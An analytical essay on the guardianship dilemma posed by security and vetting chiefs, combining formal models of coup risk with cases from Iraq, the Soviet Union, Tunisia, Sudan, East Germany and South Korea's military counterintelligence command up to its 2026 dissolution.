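Coups reappear in the model when only the general knows how large the threat is. A ruler who thinks the threat is probably small gives the general about 2.2, which prevents a coup but leaves the regime only about a 35% chance of survival if the threat turns out to be 4. A ruler who thinks it is probably large gives the general more, though slightly reduced as a precaution, and faces a coup if the threat is in fact small. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that the guardianship dilemma comes from this disagreement about the threat rather than from the threat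 itself. The dilemma weakens as the ruler's estimate gets closer to the army's.

McMahon and Slantchev's model also contradicts Egorov and Sonin's on whom to hire. A general with ability θ = 16 and resources m = 0.25 has a strength of 4, and so does one with θ = 4 and m = 1. The two are equally dangerous, but the second costs four times as much to equip. The ruler in McMahon and Slantchev's model therefore hires the most able general available, usually from the most privileged group, and controls him by limiting his resources. They cite the fate of Saddam Hussein's senior officers after the war with Iran as evidence.

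### Guards who stand aside

In Paine's model, a dictator needs soldiers to fight mass movements from outside the regime, and must choose how far to favour competence over coup prevention. The army can then defend him, stage a coup or stand aside. A competent army may stand aside even if it would never attempt a coup, because it expects to outlast him.

Dictators in Paine's model therefore favour competence only in narrow circumstances, because a competent army reliably defends the ruler only against a radical movement that threatens the survival of the whole elite, officers included. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, any sufficiently large threat makes the general loyal, because a defeated general gets nothing. Paine argues that many enemies would let the general keep his post if they won.

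Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, also models subordinates' outside options, but over many rounds. In each round the subordinate chooses how loyal to be, which sets the dictator's chance of survival, and does another job such as running economic policy.

The argument about standing aside applies even more strongly to a vetting chief, because he can stand aside without anyone noticing. Suppose he learns that some generals are plotting a coup. If he says nothing, the plot has an even chance of success, and the new rulers would give him a reward worth 40. If it fails, he keeps his job and its pay, w, and suffers a penalty of only 10, since the ruler can't prove that he knew. Silence is then worth 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × (w − 10), or 15 + w/2, which is more than he gets from loyalty whenever his pay is below 30. This holds even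 if he has no chance of seizing power himself, in which case the opening formula would have set the price of his loyalty at zero.

Paine's exception may cover this chief in a revolution. A movement of former prisoners is unlikely to keep the man who had them watched in his job, so he probably has more to fear from it than an infantry general does. He has much less to fear from a coup by officers, who would need his files as soon as they took power.

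### When the weapon is information

McMahon and Slantchev's model and Paine's describe armies. Dragu and Przeworski's agent belongs to a security service that prevents opposition, and such a service may well screen people, but in the model he controls a budget. Egorov and Sonin's vizier is the closest to a vetting chief because he alone is dangerous for what he knows, but he does not decide who gets which post either.

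McMahon and Slantchev's remedy is hard to apply to a screener. A ruler can give a brilliant general fewer tanks, but limiting what a screener may know makes the screening worse. The ruler can still deny the screener troops and the power of arrest. A screener who wants to move against the ruler then has to find partners, but he can tell from his files whom to approach.

A screener can also change numbers that the models treat as fixed. McMahon and Slantchev take the ruler's own defences as given. Suppose a general has a strength of 2 and faces a threat of 1, with the same b and c as before. He stays loyal because the threat is above the minimum of 0.78 needed for his loyalty. If a captured vetting body fills the palace guard with men who won't fight, and the ruler's effective defences fall from 1 to 0.5 without the ruler noticing, that minimum rises to 1.67. The general then attempts a coup,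 although his own strength hasn't changed.

The price of loyalty also becomes harder to work out. The ruler can count a general's tanks, but he can't easily find out what a vetting chief has learned about discontented officers. If he pays 10 because he thinks q is 0.4, but q is really 0.6, he underpays by 30. The chief has no reason to correct him, because asking for more would reveal how dangerous he has become.

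The ruler may also depend on the vetting service to tell him how serious the outside threat is. A general who exaggerates an enemy to get more troops knows that the true threat is small, which is the case in which McMahon and Slantchev's general attempts a coup. A service that knows the true threat could keep the ruler from granting those troops by reporting it honestly, or help the general get them by backing up his exaggeration.

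*Functionaries of Repression* (2025) describes the same double effect among officials who deal with protests. Some know better than their superiors which protests are "ungovernable", meaning that they can't be controlled with the tactics available. This knowledge makes the officials more effective but also gives them a chance to defy orders. When an official reports that a protest was beyond his control, his superiors may not be able to tell whether he is being honest, and the same is true when a vetting officer reports that he found nothing.

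### What the models leave out, and what researchers have tested

Each of the four models has one ruler and one agent, so they cannot be used to predict whether a second screening service would expose the first or join it. A later section gives the historical evidence on that question. The agent also acts alone. McMahon and Slantchev write that their model is "emphatically not a general model of coups" and leave out how plotters organise. The models therefore omit most of what a vetting service can do for a conspiracy, such as finding recruits and clearing them for the right posts.

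The four models also define success from the ruler's point of view. An agent counts as loyal if he serves the ruler, so a vetting chief who helps a president carry out a self-coup counts as a success. Gehlbach is working with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja on *A Relational Theory of Autocracy*, which models dictators and their right-hand men over time. The danger to the ruler again comes from the agent, who can try to take his place through a palace or military coup.

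People in McMahon and Slantchev's model are loyal only when loyalty benefits them. This is a problem for vetting, which looks for a loyal disposition. Suppose a colonel with no chance of seizing power passes an honest check and takes command of a brigade near the palace, which raises his q from 0.2 to 0.6. The check was accurate at the time, but by the opening formula his price has risen from nothing to 40. The model also suggests a different reason for a ruler's preference for his own ethnic group. Roessler sees ethnicity as a shortcut that rulers use because they can't observe loyalty, while McMahon and Slantchev see it as a sign of who profits from the existing order. If they are right, a ruler who cuts his kinsmen's privileges will also lose their loyalty.

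McMahon and Slantchev discuss evidence on these predictions only for armies. They cite research finding that coups are less likely when a country is at war or in an international crisis, as their model predicts. They acknowledge that this could also be because an army at the front has fewer opportunities for a coup, or because a crisis may rally people to the ruler. The variable that matters in their model is how far the ruler and the army disagree about the threat, which is hard to measure directly. They suggest using the length of peace as a substitute, reasoning that the two sides' estimates of the threat drift apart when no fighting tests them. Coups should then become more likely the longer peace lasts and less likely the longer a war does.

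Military spending is a less useful test. Jonathan Powell found in 2012 that better-funded armies attempt fewer coups, and that higher spending does not make coups more likely to succeed. McMahon and Slantchev reply that a military budget covers both salaries and pensions, which make officers more content, and weapons and training, which make them more dangerous. Until someone separates the two, the result is not evidence for or against their model.

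Security budgets are also hard to use as evidence about Dragu and Przeworski's prediction that corruption makes rulers less safe. Some services keep their budgets secret, as Peru's SIN did by law, and even public totals may mislead. In Dragu and Przeworski's 2018 model, the ruler responds to corruption by spending less. *Strength in Numbers* (Dragu and Gieczewski 2024) shows in a later model that higher security spending can go with lower repressive capacity when corruption and similar problems inside the services get worse. A rising budget could therefore mean that a service has grown stronger or that its officers are stealing more.

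## Security chiefs who moved against their rulers, and those who did not

There is little quantitative evidence for the models of the guardianship dilemma even for armies, and there is even less for vetting services. The evidence on security chiefs is a small set of cases. In each one, it matters what the chief controlled, what he knew that others didn't, and whose help he needed. The sources need to be read with caution, because successful plotters tell flattering stories and rulers often accuse a fallen chief of a plot that may never have existed.

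### Iraq, 1973: the late plane

Nazim Kzar ran General Security, the service that protected the leaders of Iraq's Baath regime. In June 1973 he invited the defence and interior ministers to see a new "research center" near Baghdad. According to Time's *The Plot That Failed*, the interior minister, Saadoun Ghaidan, agreed to dismiss his driver when he arrived. Kzar then had Ghaidan taken at gunpoint to a dungeon, where the defence minister, Hammad Shihab, was already a prisoner. President Ahmad Hasan al-Bakr was due to land in Baghdad the same day after a tour of Eastern Europe.

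The fullest account of the plot comes from al-Bakr's deputy, Saddam Hussein, in *Saddam Hussein meeting the Revolutionary Command Council discussing the conspiracy* (1982), a transcript of a recording, held in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. The date is probably wrong, since Saddam speaks of five years of revolution and the Baath took power in 1968. He told the meeting that Kzar had confessed to planning to kill him and al-Bakr at the airport. Asharq Al-Awsat published a similar story from the former head of the Iraqi Communist Party, but he had heard it from Saddam, so it is not independent confirmation.

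Kzar's men had the power to arrest people, and he had built two units inside his service for work he wanted to hide. Saddam said that one of them, the Ninth Section, was staffed by people with criminal records and that the interior minister did not know it existed. Kzar also knew the leaders' habits. At the end of winter he and an ally had taken Saddam to the same site. They were supposed to go without an escort, for secrecy, but a carload of Saddam's guards insisted on following. Saddam saw everything except the cellar, caught a chill in the unheated building and told al-Bakr not to go. Saddam also said that Kzar took compromising photographs of his own accomplices, which he could have used against them later.

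Kzar had no army units. Saddam said his allies were Muhammad Fadil and Abd al-Khaliq, both party leaders. Fadil admitted that he had known about the kidnappings on the day, while Abd al-Khaliq denied it. Saddam was convinced that Fadil had helped with the planning and that Abd al-Khaliq had spent months preparing opinion for the plot, but he offered the meeting no proof of either. He also argued that killing the leaders would not have put Kzar in power, because any commander of a tank regiment could then have removed him. The argument suited Saddam, who had nearly died, but it is hard to fault.

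The plot failed largely by luck. Al-Bakr's plane was late, so the people waiting for him had time to notice that the two ministers were missing. Saddam added that the leadership had "by accident" assigned protection of the airport and the route to another service, the Intelligence Service. Kzar fled towards Iran with his hostages. Helicopters found his convoy three miles from the border, and he killed Shihab and wounded Ghaidan before he was captured. Time reported 22 executions within days, and Saddam later put the total at 36.

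Quinlivan attributes Kzar's near success to his position as the regime's sole security chief. Saddam's account doesn't quite fit this. He said that two services besides Kzar's Security, Military Intelligence and Intelligence, had for months informed the leadership about operations Kzar had carried out without permission and then denied. The leaders read the reports as evidence of insubordination and put a reprimand on the agenda of the National Security Council. Saddam had reason to show that his system had worked, but he was also admitting that he had misread the warnings, which makes this part more believable. Kzar was probably the only chief with enough men and authority at home to try, though other chiefs also had informers.

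The planned reprimand may have set off the attempt. According to Saddam, Kzar told his interrogators that he felt the leaders wanted to get rid of him, though Saddam insisted that they had made no such decision. Country Studies, a US government reference series, gives another motive, describing Kzar as a Shia who resented the dominance of Sunnis and of men from Tikrit, the home town of Saddam and many of his allies. Kzar could have had both motives, but the evidence for each is thin. The regime responded by creating more security agencies.

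### The Soviet Union, 1953, 1964 and 1991

Lavrentii Beria may have planned to seize power, but he never attempted it. When Stalin died in March 1953, Beria took over a ministry that combined the secret police with the ordinary police, border guards and internal troops. His men guarded the Kremlin and the other leaders, and he had access to the files Stalin's police had kept on them. Anyone who wanted to act against him had to assume he might be listening.

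Because Lavrentiy Beria controlled the police, Nikita Khrushchev, the party secretary who organised the move against him, used the army. On 26 June 1953 a group of officers that included Marshal Georgii Zhukov entered a meeting of the leadership in the Kremlin and arrested Beria. They had entered the Kremlin in senior officials' cars, because Beria's guards would have stopped armed strangers. They held him in the building until dark and then drove him out, while army tanks moved into Moscow. His deputy, Sergei Kruglov, took over the interior ministry.

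Beria was arrested, tried in secret and, in December, executed. His colleagues accused him of preparing to seize power and of spying for Britain, but historians have not found convincing evidence of either. The descriptions of the arrest come mainly from men who took part in it, and they disagree about who played the bravest role.

Beria's power over his colleagues gave them a reason to unite against him. Each of them had seen Stalin's police destroy men of their rank, and his files were a threat to them all. He had internal troops but few of the friends he needed in the party leadership and the army.

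In October 1964 Vladimir Semichastny, the head of the KGB, joined the party leaders Leonid Brezhnev and Nikolai Podgorny in removing Khrushchev. Semichastny had reorganised the KGB's clearance work in 1962, and the KGB controlled Khrushchev's bodyguards and government telephones. Brezhnev called Khrushchev back to Moscow from a holiday at the Black Sea. Semichastny met him at the airport and, by his own later account, had changed the guards at Khrushchev's homes. The leadership then spent two days criticising Khrushchev, and the Central Committee accepted his "request" to retire.

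Khrushchev had received a warning from someone outside the service that should have warned him. His son Sergei wrote in a memoir that Vasilii Galyukov, a former bodyguard to another official, contacted the family and described the plot. Khrushchev had a colleague question Galyukov and went on holiday anyway. He had no other security service that could check the story, and he apparently found it hard to believe that such different people would conspire.

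Semichastny was a junior partner in Khrushchev's removal in 1964. He needed a majority in the party leadership, and he needed the army to stay out of it, which the defence minister agreed to. Brezhnev dismissed him in 1967, and he went quietly to a minor post in Ukraine. Decades later, after Brezhnev's death, he claimed that Brezhnev had sounded him out about having Khrushchev killed. Nobody else has been able to confirm this. Some scholars would not call the removal a coup, since the party's rules let the Central Committee remove its first secretary.

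In August 1991 the KGB chairman, Vladimir Kryuchkov, had more allies than Semichastny had. The committee that declared a state of emergency included the vice-president, the prime minister, and the ministers of defence and the interior. The head of the KGB's guards directorate joined the delegation that visited President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea on 18 August, and the KGB cut his telephone lines. Gorbachev refused to sign anything. The next morning the committee announced that he was ill and sent tanks into Moscow.

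Once again the warning had come from outside the security services. In June the mayor of Moscow, Gavriil Popov, had told the US ambassador, Jack Matlock, about a plan to remove Gorbachev. Popov wrote the message down because he assumed the KGB was listening, and he named Kryuchkov among the plotters. Matlock recalled that Gorbachev laughed off the warning when he passed it on without the names.

Kryuchkov's service had tapped the telephones of Boris Yeltsin, president of the Russian republic, and had men near his house on the morning of the coup. They never received an order to arrest him, and he drove to the parliament building and called for resistance. On the night of 20 August the commanders of the KGB's own special forces declined to storm the building. Three young men died in clashes with armoured vehicles nearby, and the defence minister then ordered his troops out of the city. Viktor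 Ivanenko, who headed a small KGB that the Russian republic had set up that spring, was on Yeltsin's side and could telephone old colleagues and argue with them.

Kryuchkov could learn a good deal from the KGB's files about who disliked Gorbachev's reforms, but not which officers would fire on a crowd, and he may not have realised that he needed to know. An officer could agree with the committee's aims and still refuse to kill civilians for it, especially when it wasn't clear who would be in charge the next week.

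### Tunisia, 1987: a doctors' certificate

Zine El Abidine Ben Ali took power in Tunisia without a battle. He was a general who had run military security and then the national security police, and by 1987 he was interior minister. In October President Habib Bourguiba, who was 84 and visibly failing, also made him prime minister, making him the constitutional successor if Bourguiba became unable to govern.

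On the night of 6 November, Ben Ali had seven doctors sign a statement that Bourguiba was no longer fit to hold office. According to later testimony, they signed without examining him that night. The National Guard, which was separate from the army and commanded by Ben Ali's friend Habib Ammar, surrounded the palace. In the morning Ben Ali announced on the radio that he was president. Ammar became interior minister, and Bourguiba spent the rest of his life, a little over twelve years, in confinement. Ben Ali stayed in power until 2011.

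To depose Bourguiba, Ben Ali needed the constitution's wording, seven doctors and one commander with troops. He knew more than anyone else about the state of the opposition. Members of an Islamist group had planned their own coup for the following day, as some later acknowledged, but it is uncertain how much Ben Ali knew about it beforehand. According to several accounts, Bourguiba was also about to dismiss him, which would put him in a similar position to Kzar. The claim of foreign help is weaker. Fulvio Martini, a former head of Italian military intelligence, said in 1999 that Italy had arranged the succession, but a spy chief has reason to exaggerate such things, and Ben Ali could have found the doctors without Italy's help.

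### Sudan, 2012 and 2019: the same man twice

Salah Gosh became director of Sudan's National Intelligence and Security Service (NISS) in 2004, and President Omar al-Bashir removed him in 2009. Militant Leadership Monitor's *Salah Gosh and the Survival of Sudan's Old Regime* attributes the removal to his failure to foresee a rebel raid on the capital, while Fanack's *Salah Abdullah Gosh* attributes it to a power struggle. Gosh became a presidential adviser and apparently did not resist his removal.

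In November 2012 Sudan arrested its former intelligence chief, Salah Gosh, on suspicion of plotting a coup. Militant Leadership Monitor reports that intelligence officers had grown suspicious because he had recently moved 25 relatives to the United States. People move their families abroad for many reasons, however. Several other detainees said that the plot's intended leader was a brigadier known as Wad Ibrahim. The government claimed that Gosh had confessed, but it never published a confession and released him without charge in July 2013. Fanack notes that many people did not believe the accusation. El Gazouli's *Another Coup in Sudan* treats the affair as part of a split inside the country's Islamic movement, which the state tried to settle with a purge. Some kind of conspiracy seems likely, but Gosh's part in it remains an allegation.

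Al-Bashir reappointed Gosh as head of the NISS in February 2018. By the following winter the economy was failing and protesters filled the streets. Reuters reconstructed what happened next from interviews with a dozen people, most of them unnamed. In January 2019 Gosh visited eight opposition leaders in a Khartoum prison and asked them to support a plan for a new political system, saying the United Arab Emirates had promised fuel and aid. He returned ten days later and visited 26 cells, and the prisoners then got cigarettes and a television. An opposition leader who was there described both visits, and a source close to Gosh confirmed the first conversation.

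On 6 April protesters set up camp outside the defence ministry, close to al-Bashir's residence, and the NISS did nothing to stop them. Gosh won over the defence minister, the army's chief of staff and the head of the police. Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, joined last. His paramilitary Rapid Support Forces numbered in the tens of thousands and controlled the capital. On the night of 10 April Gosh told al-Bashir that his men would contain or crush the camp. Four sources, one of whom had been in the room, gave Reuters this account. Al-Bashir went to bed, and when he woke four hours later, regular soldiers had replaced his palace guards.

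The spokesman of the new military council confirmed on the record that Gosh had played a leading role. The claim that he telephoned Emirati intelligence in advance comes from anonymous sources, and the Emirati government did not answer Reuters' questions about it.

Gosh betrayed al-Bashir mainly by telling him that all was well, a screener's tactic that the formal models mostly leave out. The deception worked because al-Bashir, whose service had a large armed wing and informers everywhere, had nobody else on hand that night who could contradict its chief. In 2012, by contrast, Gosh no longer ran the service, which had itself watched his family's travel.

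Gosh lasted two days on the military council. Protesters hated him for beatings and torture they blamed on the NISS, and he resigned on 13 April. Hemedti, who had the troops, became the most powerful man in the country. Militant Leadership Monitor reports that when police came to search Gosh's house in May, NISS agents threatened them with a heavy machine gun. In January 2020 former NISS men mutinied over their severance terms, and Hemedti blamed Gosh without giving public proof.

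### Mielke, and the chiefs who went quietly

The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, was a unitary agency, the kind of service that should worry a ruler most. In the early 1950s it had about 0.6 officers per thousand citizens, the lowest figure among the six countries Thomson compares. By 1989 it had some 91,000 staff, or about 5.5 per thousand, as well as its own guards regiment of around 11,000 soldiers. Erich Mielke ran it from 1957 to 1989 and never tried to take power.

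Soviet troops are probably the main reason the Stasi never staged a coup. More than 300,000 of them were stationed in East Germany, and as Thomson notes, the country's leaders had relied on Soviet units to put down the uprising of 1953. Whoever ruled in East Berlin needed Moscow's consent, and a Stasi coup without it would have lasted hours. The Stasi's chief, Erich Mielke, also had a good deal to lose. He sat in the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, and enjoyed the regime's privileges. He had been a deputy to the Stasi's first minister, Wilhelm Zaisser, and must have noticed that Zaisser lost his post in 1953, about a month after Beria's arrest, for joining a challenge to the party leader Walter Ulbricht.

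In October 1989, Erich Mielke, the head of the Stasi, joined the rest of the Politburo in turning against Erich Honecker, who was 77 and recovering from surgery. Participants remembered Mielke threatening to reveal what he knew. A red suitcase in his office was later found to contain papers showing that Honecker had behaved less heroically as a prisoner of the Nazis than his official biography suggested. Mielke had kept this file for years, but if he used it, he did so only to help a majority that already existed.

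The seven permanent chairmen of the KGB between its founding in 1954 and the coup of 1991 show much the same pattern. Ivan Serov went to military intelligence in 1958, and Vitalii Fedorchuk moved to the interior ministry. Aleksandr Shelepin, Yurii Andropov and Viktor Chebrikov moved up to the party secretariat, and Andropov became leader of the country in 1982 by election within the party. Semichastny and Kryuchkov each helped to move against a ruler. Kryuchkov may have done so partly to keep his post, since a few weeks before the coup the KGB had bugged a conversation in which Gorbachev discussed replacing him. None of the other six used force to resist losing the post. A more recent example is Zhou Yongkang, who oversaw China's domestic security organs until 2012 and whom Thomson calls one of the country's most powerful figures. Xi Jinping had him stripped of his party positions and arrested,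 and there has never been solid evidence for rumours of a coup plot involving him.

A security chief facing dismissal has little time to build a conspiracy, which takes weeks, because a ruler can remove him in an afternoon and his subordinates will start looking to his successor as soon as they hear of it. A ruler who offers him a comfortable new job also gives him more to lose by fighting. Cases in which chiefs left quietly do not show that dismissal is safe, though. Rulers can choose when to dismiss a chief and may leave alone the ones they fear most, so the chiefs who left quietly may have done so partly because they were less dangerous.

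### What the coup datasets record

No published count seems to show how often security chiefs lead coups compared with army officers, although several teams have compiled lists of coups that come close to showing this.

*Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne 2011), the most widely used list of coups, doesn't identify which ones security chiefs led. Its codebook includes each event's country, date, outcome and source, but not its leader. Coups by security chiefs qualify for the list, which isn't limited to the military, but they aren't marked. The rule that a coup must be illegal would probably exclude Khrushchev's removal.

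*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) classifies 477 military coups and attempts between 1950 and 2017 by who led them. Combat officers, defined as political outsiders, led 286, and elite officers, such as defence ministers, chiefs of staff and junta members, led the other 191. Attempts by elite officers were much more likely to succeed. The list covers only coups by officers of the regular armed forces and excludes events led by civilians. It therefore omits coups by civilian intelligence chiefs, but a coup by a general who runs the secret police may be included among the elite-officer coups, where Ben Ali's would fit. The August 1991 attempt counts only if the coders treated the defence minister, and not Kryuchkov, as a leader.

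*Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre 2023) identifies the leaders of 474 coups between 1950 and 2020. Soldiers led most of them, with senior officers the largest group and civilians only a small number. Civilian security chiefs can therefore have led only a few of these coups, but the data don't distinguish them from politicians, or generals in military counterintelligence from infantry generals. The Colpus data, introduced in *Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright 2021), are probably the best starting point, since they cover the identity and goals of coup-makers and their ties to the regime. The Cline Center codes the type of actor, such as the military or rebels, and many accusations against security chiefs would belong among its conspiracies.

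Nobody has published the number of coups led by security chiefs, and even a good count would have to be compared with the number of chiefs, since there are far fewer of them than army officers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that security chiefs led 10 of some 480 coups since 1950, or about 2%. If 70 autocracies each appointed a new chief every five years for 70 years, there were 980 chiefs, and about one in a hundred led a coup. Five top military posts per country with the same turnover would make 4,900 officers, and if they led all 191 elite-officer coups, the rate is about one in 26. On these assumptions, a security chief would be about a quarter as likely to lead a coup as a top general. The two would be about equally likely if chiefs had led 38 coups rather than 10.

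Coup labels also obscure the role of security chiefs. Generals announced al-Bashir's removal, and most lists would treat it as a military coup, which it also was. A security chief who supplies the plan, the reassurance and the recruits will seldom be listed as the leader if somebody else supplies the tanks.

### What the successful cases have in common

| Case | Chief's own force | Other troops | Ruler's position | Who could report on the chief | Result |
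|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beria, 1953 | Internal troops, Kremlin guards | Army joined his rivals | Stalin dead, power shared | No rival service | Arrested before any attempt |
| Semichastny, 1964 | Leaders' bodyguards | Army stood aside | On holiday, short of allies | No rival service; a former bodyguard gave a warning | Khrushchev removed |
| Kzar, 1973 | Armed security men | None | Secure, returning from abroad | Two other services | Failed |
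| Ben Ali, 1987 | Police | National Guard | Aged 84 and ill | No known rival | Became president |
| Kryuchkov, 1991 | KGB special forces | Army units that hesitated | On holiday, cut off | Russian republic's new KGB | Failed |
| Gosh, 2019 | Armed wing of the NISS | Army, police, Rapid Support Forces | Facing mass protest, short of money | No known rival | Al-Bashir removed; Gosh out in two days |

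In all three successes, commanders of other forces joined the chief or at least stood aside. Each ruler was also ill, isolated or facing a crisis, and no second service seems to have been reporting on the chief's own. Kzar lacked all three advantages and still came close, which suggests that surprise helped. Kryuchkov failed despite having most of them, because the troops his allies commanded would not see the coup through.

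Physical control of the ruler also seems important. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, a study of coups between 1950 and 2017, finds that plotters who capture the leader are more likely to succeed, and that capture is less likely where the regime has a presidential guard as a counterweight. A security chief who runs the guards, or can have them replaced overnight, can remove that protection from the inside. Capturing the leader is not always enough, however. The plotters against Gorbachev held him for three days, but Yeltsin led the resistance and the coup failed.

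Six cases can't establish causes, and these six are famous partly because something dramatic happened. The ruler's weakness is especially hard to interpret because it may help a plot succeed, but a sensible chief will also wait for it, so there are fewer failed attempts against strong rulers than there would be if chiefs struck at random. The absence of a rival service is a more plausible cause, because in 1964 and 1991 outsiders warned the rulers, who had no way to check the warnings and did not heed them. Kzar's case shows that a ruler can also have the reports and misread them.

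When a security chief helps to remove a ruler, the troops allied with him seem to decide who rules afterwards. Semichastny and Gosh both helped to remove a ruler, then lost their posts under the men whose support they had needed. Ben Ali took power himself, as did Chun Doo-hwan, the head of South Korea's military counterintelligence, in 1979 and 1980. Ben Ali and Chun were career army officers with friends in command of soldiers near the capital.

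## South Korea's military counterintelligence command, 1977 to 2026

Chun had run South Korea's military counterintelligence command for nine months when its men arrested the army chief of staff in December 1979, which opened his way to the presidency. Forty-five years later another commander, Yeo In-hyung, used the same organisation to help President Yoon Suk Yeol attempt a self-coup. In between, governments had renamed it three times, from the Armed Forces Security Command to the Defense Security Command in 1991, the Defense Security Support Command in 2018 and the Defense Counterintelligence Command in 2022. The defence ministry dissolved it on 31 July 2026. Because Chun acted for himself and Yeo for his president, a reform that would have stopped one might not have stopped the other.

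### How Chun took power

The command grew out of a special unit that the army set up in 1950. In 1977 the government of Park Chung-hee, a general who had taken power in a coup in 1961, merged the security and counterintelligence bodies of the army, navy and air force (Segye Ilbo, *민간인 사찰·정치 개입 흑역사 반복… 방첩사 49년 만에 해체*). One commander had people in units throughout the armed forces, and they reported to him rather than to the officers around them. Park also had the Korean Central Intelligence Agency (KCIA), a civilian service that competed with the command for his attention.

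Kang Chang-sung, who headed the army's own security command, had already come across Chun in 1973. While investigating a general suspected of disloyalty, Kang uncovered Hanahoe, a secret fraternity of career officers that Chun and his academy classmates led. Its members helped one another get good postings near the capital. By most accounts Park let Kang remove some of them but protected Chun, and Kang soon had to move to another post. In March 1979 Park put Chun in charge of the merged command.

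On 26 October 1979 Kim Jae-gyu, the director of the KCIA, shot Park dead at a dinner. The killing disgraced the KCIA, the command's main rival. Chun's men arrested Kim within hours. The government declared martial law, and Chun, as head of the command, led a joint investigation headquarters with authority over the police, the prosecutors and what remained of the KCIA.

Chun still answered to General Jeong Seung-hwa, the army chief of staff, who became martial law commander. Jeong was reportedly planning to move Chun to a minor command on the east coast. But Jeong had been in a nearby building on the night of the murder, at Kim's invitation, which made him a possible suspect in Chun's investigation.

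On the evening of 12 December, men from the command went to Jeong's residence, exchanged fire with his guards and took him away for questioning. Chun meanwhile asked President Choi Kyu-hah to approve the arrest. Choi refused to sign without the defence minister, who had gone into hiding, and did not give way until about five the next morning. The command's staff listened to the army's telephone lines and learned which generals were trying to bring troops into Seoul against them. Chun's friends rang those generals' subordinates to urge them not to send the troops. Paratroopers shot and captured their own commander, who had sided with Jeong. Roh Tae-woo, Chun's classmate and fellow Hanahoe member, brought troops from his division near the North Korean border.

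The command provided few of the troops that night. Most came from units whose commanders belonged to Hanahoe or sympathised with it. Chun's position gave him access to wiretaps and, probably more important, control of the investigation into the president's murder. Another general who seized Jeong, the army chief, would have been an obvious mutineer, but Chun could say he was questioning a suspect, which gave hesitant officers a reason to wait. In 1997 a court cleared Jeong of any part in the murder.

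In April 1980 Chun also became acting director of the KCIA, which put both main intelligence services under him. In May he extended martial law to the whole country and had leading politicians arrested. Troops killed protesters in Gwangju that month. He became president in September. Roh took over the command and succeeded him as president in 1988. In 1996 a court convicted both men of mutiny and insurrection, and the government pardoned them the following year.

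### Scandals, new names and the reform of 2018

In 1990 a conscript named Yun Seok-yang deserted from the command with files showing that it was watching about 1,300 civilians, including opposition politicians, trade unionists and clergy. The government responded by renaming the command. In 1993 President Kim Young-sam went further, dismissing the head of the command and the army chief and purging members of Hanahoe, Chun's network of officers, from senior posts. The network did not recover, but the command, which Chun had also used, continued its work.

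Roh Moo-hyun, president from 2003 to 2008, ended the counterintelligence commander's practice of reporting privately to the president. His successor, Lee Myung-bak, revived it.

Two scandals led to the next reform. After the ferry Sewol sank in 2014, killing 304 people, members of the command spied on the victims' families. Then, in July 2018, a plan for martial law became public. The command's staff had drafted it in early 2017, while the Constitutional Court was deciding whether to remove President Park Geun-hye. It described how troops could take control and how the authorities could stop the National Assembly from voting to lift martial law. Whether anyone meant to carry it out was disputed.

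President Moon Jae-in dissolved the command and set up a successor on 1 September 2018. He cut the staff from about 4,200 to about 2,900, returned hundreds of people to their original services, and appointed a commander from outside. A new decree forbade political activity and gave staff the right to object to unlawful orders.

The 2018 reform cut the command's staff but did little to change what the remaining staff did. The Korea Herald's *South Korea's military counterintelligence command reform takes shape, concerns remain* notes that intelligence gathering, personnel monitoring and criminal investigation stayed within one chain of command each time the command was renamed. The staff cut lasted, and the command had around 3,000 people in July 2026, according to NewsTomato's *방첩 부대원 460여명 원복…해체 1주일 앞두고 인사명령* (2026). Yeo can therefore hardly have needed a larger organisation for what he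 did in 2024.

The command also did legitimate work that somebody had to do. The director of the National Intelligence Service (NIS), the KCIA's successor, is responsible for checking the loyalty and reliability of people in sensitive posts and can delegate checks to the defence minister, for whom the command carried them out. Investigators can ask a person's colleagues what he is like, and when they do, they will hear about his politics as well as his debts.

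Other offices used what the command collected. *하면 불법사찰, 안 하면 직무유기… 방첩 요원 '세평 수집' 딜레마* (백, 2026) reports that the command held files on 590,000 reservists, covering their conduct on active duty. Between 2018 and May 2026, officials drew on these files 211 times: 126 times for the presidential office, 68 for the NIS and 17 for the Presidential Security Service, which guards the president. The presidential office accounted for 60% of the uses, in a period that began with the reform meant to keep the command out of politics. The figures don't show which presidents' staff asked for the files, or why.

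A presidential decree defined the command's duties, so a president could restore the old command without parliament's consent. Yoon's government changed the decree in 2022, when it restored "counterintelligence" to the name. Yeo took command in November 2023. He had attended the same high school as Yoon and Kim Yong-hyun, who headed the Presidential Security Service at the time and later became defence minister.

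### The night of 3 December 2024

Yoon declared martial law on television late on 3 December 2024. Soldiers went to the National Assembly and the National Election Commission, and withdrew soon after lawmakers voted to lift the decree. The attempt lasted about six hours. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Two years after martial law, 75 have been indicted*, the Supreme Court ruled on 19 November 2026 that the declaration was unconstitutional and unlawful. The judges found that no national emergency existed and that the troops and police had gone out to seize control of the Assembly, media outlets and other institutions.

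On Yoon's orders, Yeo's command sent people to the election commission to investigate claims of electoral fraud that far-right groups had spread, as Bahk (2026) recounts in *Defense ministry to dismantle counterintelligence command*. It also organised teams to arrest politicians. Kim Yong-hyun gave Yeo the names, and Yeo asked the head of the national police to locate them. Hong Jang-won, then the first deputy director of the NIS, testified that Yeo had read him a list by phone and asked for the same help.

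Yeo's requests for help show how narrow the command's knowledge was. It had files on generals but could not locate a dozen or so well-known politicians at night without the police or the civilian service. Hong said he did nothing about the request. Special prosecutors nevertheless indicted him and three other former senior NIS officials in August 2026 on charges of performing key duties in an insurrection. That trial is at an early stage.

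Prosecutors also looked into reports that the command's staff had prepared in advance for a joint investigation headquarters, the body Chun had led in 1979 and Yeo would have led under martial law.

Eleven lawmakers from the People Power Party, on whose ticket Yoon had won the presidency, dispute that the command as a whole took part. In a statement carried by Asia Today's *국힘, 국방장관 방첩사 해체 선언에 “안보 자해행위”*, they said that nobody in it except the commander had known of the plan beforehand, that none of its members had entered a constitutional institution, and that it had been one of the most passive units that night. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but part of their claim fits other evidence. The soldiers who photographed servers inside the election commission came from the Defense Intelligence Command, a separate body. If Yeo's own men did hang back, he had the same problem as Kryuchkov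 had with the KGB's special forces in 1991, and his power over other officers' promotions did not help him solve it.

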